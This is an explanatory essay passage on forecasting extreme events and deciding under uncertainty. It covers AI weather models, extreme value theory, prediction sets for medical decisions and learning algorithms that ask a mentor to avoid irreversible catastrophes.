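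A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have helped only partly. It could have flagged the forecasts that started from a strong storm, since no training sample had such low pressure in the tropics. But a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, it was still in the familiar range, and most of the forecast that followed stayed in that range too. An emergency manager would have seen an ordinary forecast of a moderate storm.

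The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. It then forecast that unseen storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, although it was usually less accurate than a model trained on all the data. It had apparently learned from strong storms in other oceans. Deep winter storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure is just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

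The same distinction may explain a successful forecast of heavy rain around Dubai. In April 2024, an area around the city got 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, nearly twice the maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data for that area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. FuXi, which also appeared in the earlier study, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 millimetres.

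The researchers distinguish *extrapolation*, where a model learns about an extreme from weaker events in the same place, from *translocation*, where it learns from equally strong events of the same kind elsewhere. The training data contained many similar storms that brought as much rain to other regions as fell in Dubai. The researchers partly retrained a model on altered data and traced which regions influenced its forecasts. They found support for translocation and no evidence of extrapolation. This result is less conclusive than the cyclone experiment because they did not retrain the models from scratch. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the storm well, so the case shows that AI models can forecast such an event, but not that they do so better than physics models.

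Translocation is much like borrowing evidence from related diseases, and it has the same weakness. It works if the unfamiliar event follows the same mechanism as the familiar ones, but a forecaster may not know in advance whether it does.

### Good tracks and weak winds

Tropical cyclones also show that a model can be good at forecasting one part of an extreme event and poor at another. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics ensemble. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability than the physics ensemble to the places where the storm went. If the storms were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 77–97%, so the advantage is clear despite the small number of storms.

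However, the AI forecasts underestimated the strongest winds for the first several days, and the ensembles were miscalibrated. One likely reason for the difference is that the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are not rare, whereas its peak winds are. The evaluation included only real storms that reached hurricane strength, so it can't show how often the models forecast a cyclone that never forms, which matters for evacuation decisions.

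Some of the weakness comes from the training data. ERA5 is too coarse to capture the narrow ring of strongest wind, so a model that reproduces it perfectly will still understate a hurricane's strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that also learns from expert records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. These records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with about 20 terabytes of general weather data. With them, the model's error score for wind strength is less than half that of ECMWF's ensemble at many lead times, though the model is still slightly overconfident.

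The new model is also fast enough to produce 1,000 forecasts at a time instead of the usual 50. If an event has a 1% chance, there is a 61% probability that none of 50 independent forecasts includes it, while at least one of 1,000 almost certainly will. More forecasts don't help if the model can't produce the event, as with the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms.

Physics models remain useful here. Alet and colleagues added their AI model to the averages of existing models that the US National Hurricane Center uses. This reduced errors by an average of 28% for storm position and 6% for wind strength, partly because the AI and physics models make different mistakes. At long lead times, the existing average predicted wind strength more accurately than the AI model alone.

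### Estimating how rare an unseen event is

A forecast for next week is of little use to an engineer who is designing a sea wall. The engineer needs the *return period* of a flood, the average number of years between floods at least that high, and the flood in question may be higher than any on record. *Extreme value theory* estimates this from the largest events that people have measured. For most common distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

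P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is positive, very large events are relatively common. If it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). If it is negative, no event can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

Suppose a harbour has 50 years of measurements, in which 50 storm surges exceeded 2 metres and the highest reached 3.4 metres. The best fit is σ = 0.3 metres and ξ = 0.1. The chance that a surge above 2 metres also exceeds 4 metres is then

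(1 + 0.1 × 2/0.3)^(−10) = 0.6%.

With one surge above 2 metres a year, the return period of a 4-metre surge is about 165 years.

That figure is far less certain than it looks. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.16 for 50 surges, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.2 to 0.4. The table shows the return period for several values of ξ in that range, using approximately the best-fitting scale for each value given the same data.

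| Shape (ξ) | Scale (σ) | Return period of a 4-metre surge |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.38 m | Never (the limit is 3.9 m) |
| 0 | 0.33 m | 430 years |
| 0.1 | 0.30 m | 165 years |
| 0.4 | 0.22 m | 46 years |

From the data, we can't tell a surge that most people in the town will live to see from one that is impossible. Narrowing the interval for ξ to ±0.05 would take about 1,900 years of measurements. The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same, which is false when the sea is rising.

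### Simulated extremes

Where the physics is well understood, a computer can simulate centuries of weather that the record lacks. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) simulated 50,000 summers with a simple climate model to measure how often extreme heatwaves occurred in it. They then tested methods that need less computation against that frequency.

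Extreme value theory, applied to 400 simulated years at a time, gave ranges that contained the true return periods, but for heatwaves that occur about once in 10,000 years, the ranges were up to four times as wide as those from the researchers' own method. An AI model trained on 100 years of the simulation gave wrong return periods even for heatwaves that occur every few decades. Developers can test other models the same way, by training them on a short stretch of a simulation and testing them on extremes from the rest.

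The researchers' own method simulates the weather with a physics-based model and uses the AI model only to choose which simulations to continue. It starts 400 simulations in early July. At set times, the AI model forecasts which are heading for a heatwave, and the method copies those and drops some of the others. Each copy gets less weight in the final calculation, so the copying doesn't inflate the estimated frequency. This gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, typically in a small fraction of the computing time. Errors in the AI model's forecasts mostly make the method less efficient, without biasing the answer.

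The accuracy of the answer still depends on the climate model, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely that model matches the real climate. Simulating patients has the same problem, but the equations of air flow are much better established than the course of a disease with twelve known patients.

Researchers can also use simulations to produce a particular disaster. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. They searched for small changes to the initial weather that would make it hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy. Such storms could serve as training data or as scenarios for emergency planners, although the model was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

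The search does not show how likely the storm is. In 1,000 simulations with random changes of similar size, none came close to it. According to *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*, Lin and Emanuel, who introduced the term "gray swan" to climate science, argued that predicting one is useful in practice only if the prediction includes a probability. Adding many manufactured storms to a training set without correcting for their rarity may also make the model predict them too often.

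### When there is no physics to rely on

Many decisions depend on events for which nobody has reliable equations, such as progress in AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and *superforecasters* (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

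Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but they were also too low. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

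Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends, a sensible approach when a change may be temporary. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both errors kept his forecasts too close to past experience, much like the AI weather models' soft cap.

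Other evidence is more favourable to forecasters. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasts less than a year ahead may be easier because the trend has less time to change.

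Todd's ranking of forecasters also has a weakness similar to the forecaster's dilemma. It covers one period of fast progress, so someone who always predicts fast progress would score well even without any insight. Zhang and colleagues could check their result in a second year and for three kinds of weather record, but there is only one history of AI progress to check against. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so a dozen missed forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

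The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now probably match superforecasters on a benchmark of forecasting questions. This result is useful for questions like those in the benchmark. It is much weaker evidence of how well the systems forecast events outside the record, because superforecasters were among those whose forecasts of AI progress were furthest off.

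## Choosing an action when a mistake cannot be undone

An emergency manager who gets a storm forecast still has to decide whether to evacuate the town. The right choice depends on how likely a dangerous storm is and on how much harm each mistake would do. An unnecessary evacuation wastes money and a few days, but if people stay and the storm kills some of them, nobody can undo that. Doctors with an uncertain diagnosis face the same kind of choice.

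### When to treat

Suppose a patient may have a rare disease. Treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm through side effects, leaving a sick one untreated does 9, and the other two outcomes do none. If p is the chance of disease, the expected harm is 1 − p for treating and 9p for not treating. Treating is better when

1 − p < 9p, so p > 10%.

(Chow's rule for when a system should answer comes from the same kind of comparison.) But if the disease has few known patients, doctors may know only that p is between 2% and 30%, a range that includes the threshold.

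*Expected utility* reasoning recommends the action with the best average result. This requires a single probability, so someone has to judge how plausible each value in the range is. If all are equally plausible, the average is 16%, and treating is better (0.84 units of expected harm, against 1.44 for not treating). If low values are more plausible and the average is 6%, not treating is better (0.54 units, against 0.94 for treating). The recommendation depends on this prior judgment, which data from a dozen patients can't confirm.

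*Worst-case* reasoning needs no prior. It selects the action with the lowest maximum expected harm. That action is treating, which has a maximum of 0.98 units, when p is 2%, while not treating has a maximum of 2.70, when p is 30%. Treating would be selected even if the experts were almost sure that p was 2%, where it has over five times the expected harm of not treating.

The disagreement disappears if the doctor can order an accurate test whose cost and discomfort amount to 0.15 units.

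| Action | Expected harm if p = 2% | If p = 10% | If p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Do not treat | 0.18 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| Test, then treat only if sick | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Testing is best across the whole range, so nobody has to settle which probability is right or how cautious to be.

Hullman and colleagues define the value of information as how much it reduces the expected harm of the best action. For a perfect test, this is the smaller of 1 − p and 9p, which peaks at 0.90 when p is 10%. A test is therefore worth most when the doctor has the least reason to prefer either action. A test that is right for 95% of sick and 95% of healthy patients is worth less. At p = 2%, using it does 0.21 units of expected harm, slightly more than not treating, but it is the best option above about 2.3%.

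### Refusing has a cost too

If an AI system declines to advise on this patient, the patient still either gets the treatment or doesn't. The expected harm from declining depends on what the hospital does by default, so developers can't call a refusal safe without knowing that default. If the hospital leaves such patients untreated, the expected harm can be as high as 2.70 units. It is between 0.70 and 0.98 if the hospital treats when in doubt, and 0.15 if it orders the test.

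The safe default also depends on the treatment. If the treatment is removing an organ, which does 20 units of harm to a healthy patient, the threshold for treating rises to 20/(20 + 9), or 69%. Not treating is then better across the whole range of probabilities from 2% to 30%.

A reversible action has a further advantage, because later information can still change the outcome. After a cardiac arrest, doctors who continue life support can stop it a week later, but they can't reverse a withdrawal. Continuing is a sensible default while the chance of recovery is unclear, although it may prolong the patient's suffering. With a fast-spreading infection, however, doing nothing may be the irreversible choice.

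### Prediction sets and the worst case

A doctor who wants to avoid bad outcomes may care less about the average result than about the result they can count on in, say, 95% of cases. In finance this is called *value at risk*. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets suit such a doctor, who should use them with the worst-case rule described earlier. They also prove that a set contains all the information the doctor needs if developers design it around the harms and benefits of each action.

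*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows that looking for the action with the best value at risk at the 95% level is the same as looking for the best worst case over all sets of outcomes with 95% coverage. An action's value at risk is the result that it reaches or exceeds with 95% probability. The outcomes that give at least this result form a set with 95% coverage, and this result is the worst in the set.

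Kiyani and colleagues tested the worst-case rule on chest X-rays that were normal or showed pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were doing nothing, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. In their scoring, doing nothing earns 10 points for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further testing earns 4 and 8 respectively. If a patient has a 60% chance of being healthy and a 40% chance of having COVID-19, doing nothing has the higher average score (6.0 against 5.6). But if the prediction set includes both possibilities, the rule selects testing, because its lowest possible score is 4, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

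The expected-utility rule did nothing for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. With 98% coverage, the worst-case rule reduced that share to under 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. That is a good trade-off, but it also suggests the scoring understated the harm of missing COVID-19. If doing nothing for these patients is a disaster, it should score far below zero, and the expected-utility rule would then choose it less often too. In a second test, on film recommendations, the worst-case rule made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users disliked, but average utility fell by 15%.

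These results assume that the action doesn't change the outcome being predicted, as when a doctor chooses a treatment for a disease the patient already has. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the rule to cases where it does, such as when surgery affects a patient's survival. Each action then has its own prediction set. Calibrating those sets is harder, because nobody sees how a patient would have fared with a different treatment.

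### Too timid and too bold

The worst-case rule ignores how likely each outcome in the set is, which can make it far too cautious about rare diseases. Class-wise prediction sets, for example, include the rarest diseases for every patient. In the treatment example, following the rule would then mean treating everyone. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, treating 10,000 people causes 9,999 units of harm and prevents 9.

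*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) found a similar problem in tutoring, where it is hard to predict which teaching strategy is right. The prediction sets were often large, and more than half included generic answers. The worst-case rule then favoured replies that suited those answers. A lower coverage target would shrink the sets but make them less reliable.

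The worst-case rule can also be too risky, because it ignores everything outside the set. Suppose a 95% set contains only minor illnesses. Sending the patient home does at most 1 unit of harm if the set contains the true illness, but 1,000 if the patient has a deadly disease that isn't in it. Admitting the patient does 5 units either way. The rule sends the patient home because it considers only the illnesses in the set, where the harm is at most 1 unit.

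Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct for this. If a is the share of cases in which the set may miss the truth, and h_in and h_out are the worst harms inside and outside it, the highest possible expected harm is

h_in + a × (h_out − h_in)

whenever h_out is the larger of the two. For sending the patient home this gives 1 + 0.05 × 999, or about 51 units, so admission is much better.

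Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test with ten times the penalty for severe mistakes. As they allowed the sets to miss the truth more often, Kiyani and colleagues' rule did much worse. The corrected rule remained stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes.

For rare diseases, however, the correction can make decisions too cautious again, because it assumes that every patient whose illness is outside the set could have the deadliest disease. If only one patient in 10,000 has it, sending patients home does about 1.1 units of expected harm, and admitting them all is an overreaction. Choosing sensibly between the two requires at least a rough idea of how common the disease is.

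### Learning by asking instead of trying

All these rules assume that someone knows which outcomes each action can have. A system could learn these outcomes by trial and error, as most learning theory assumes, but that is unacceptable if one bad trial can kill a patient. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a system that can instead ask a *mentor*, such as a senior doctor.

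The system makes T decisions in a row. Each time, it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. If μ_t is the chance that decision t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

The system tries to maximize this product. Small risks add up, and a system that is 99.9% safe on each decision has only a 37% chance of staying safe through 1,000 decisions. The system never observes μ_t, because a patient's survival doesn't show how close they came to dying. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

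The system's *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own. Learning theorists usually require only that the average regret per decision approach zero as T grows, which still allows any number of disasters. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero. They also want the share of decisions on which the system asks for help to approach zero, since a system that always asks saves the mentor no work.

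Their negative theorem shows that this is impossible in general. If the share of decisions on which the system asks a question approaches zero, then in some situations the mentor is perfectly safe but the system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of case, and the safe action for one kind reveals nothing about the others. A system that asks 1,000 questions in a million decisions has to guess for at least 9,000 kinds, and it guesses wrong about half the time, or about 450,000 times. Even if each wrong guess adds a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, the system has a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

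The positive theorem adds two assumptions. One is *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. If x and x′ are two cases, using the mentor's action for x′ in case x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number.

The other assumption is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as rules of the form "treat if the risk score is above some threshold". The class must have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of cases for which its rules can produce every possible combination of decisions. The cases must also not be too concentrated in a few places, unless the class meets a stricter limit, a finite Littlestone dimension. Under these assumptions, both the total regret and the share of cases in which the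 AI asks the mentor approach zero.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Propose an action using the rules that have best matched the mentor's answers so far.
2. Find the most similar earlier case in which the system asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that case is close enough, take the proposed action. Otherwise, ask the mentor and do what they would do.
4. Occasionally ask at random as well, to keep improving the proposals.

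Learning makes wrong proposals rare, and the similarity check limits the damage from each one. If the system acts only when the earlier case is within distance ε, a wrong action adds at most L × ε to the risk.

### Environments with no way back

The only goal in that model is to avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend it to systems that must also achieve something. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, the system can't know which is which, and it can't try one and go back.

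Many earlier definitions of regret miss this problem because they measure the system's performance only in the situations it ends up in. Once it is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so any action counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the system's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Under similar assumptions, they prove that nearly the same algorithm comes close to the mentor's average reward while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor approaches zero. They describe this as possibly the first formal proof that a system can do both in an unknown environment with irreversible mistakes and no limit on the number of situations.

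The guarantee takes effect very slowly when a case has many features. If n is the number of features, the limit on the share of questions shrinks in proportion to

1/T^(1/(2n + 2)).

If constants are ignored, the share falls to 10% after 10,000 decisions when one number describes each case, but only after 10²² when ten numbers do. A patient's record contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

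### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case and sometimes asks a mentor for help. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. It then takes the most probable models until they cover a chosen share β of the total probability, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. The agent lets the mentor act more often when the mentor seems more likely to improve on that plan.

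Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. If β is high enough, it will also probably never cause an event that has not happened before, whatever that event is, so the designers don't have to list the disasters they fear.

The proof uses an imaginary world for each such event. That world is exactly like the real one until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. No observation can rule this world out beforehand. As long as it is among the models the agent considers, any plan that causes the event looks worthless. If w is the probability that the agent gives this world at the start, the chance that the agent never causes the event first is at least

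1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million, a 90% guarantee requires a β of 99.99999%. An agent that cautious accounts for very improbable worlds and may defer many decisions to the mentor for a long time. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models, and they give no upper limit on how long it takes to match the mentor.

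Avoiding unprecedented events can be a drawback with rare diseases, because the first correct diagnosis of a new disease is also unprecedented. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave that diagnosis to the mentor, which is sensible only if the mentor can make it.

### Testing the assumptions on rare cases

The guarantees for asking a mentor are limited by how good the mentor is. If a specialist who has never seen the disease is right about 60% of patients who have it, a system that matches the specialist is wrong about 40% of them. Plaut and colleagues say that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application. A hospital can follow that advice by not using the system for these patients, but it still has to treat them.

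Both theories also assume that the mentor decides in the same way whether or not the system has asked for help. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. Cohen and Hutter also mention that a mentor who watches a system and steps in when necessary may fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions, even if the mentor would never take those actions.

Similarity is probably the weakest assumption for rare cases. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the system would have to treat the two spots as very different. Their algorithm doesn't require the value of L, but it does require a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Nobody has one, and if a detector missed a rare disease with familiar early signs,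 the system would act without asking for help.

The algorithm works well when the system recognises that a case is unfamiliar. With only twelve known patients, few new ones will closely resemble an earlier case, so the system will ask the specialist about nearly all of them. This saves the specialist no time, but it is right for such a disease.

The remaining assumption is that the mentor's answer arrives before the system must act. Asking about a rare disease may mean waiting weeks for a specialist or a gene test. Suppose that in the treatment example, waiting for the test does 3 units of harm to a sick patient. The expected harm of testing first is then 0.15 + 3p. If p is 30%, this is 1.05 units, worse than the 0.70 for treating at once. If p is 10%, testing first is still better, at 0.45 against 0.90.

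The hospital therefore needs to decide in advance what to do while it waits. If doctors can stop the treatment early with little harm, they can start it, order the test and stop if the result is negative. Suppose the short treatment prevents the harm from the delay and does only 0.1 units of harm to a healthy patient. The expected harm is then between 0.22 and 0.25 units for any p between 2% and 30%.
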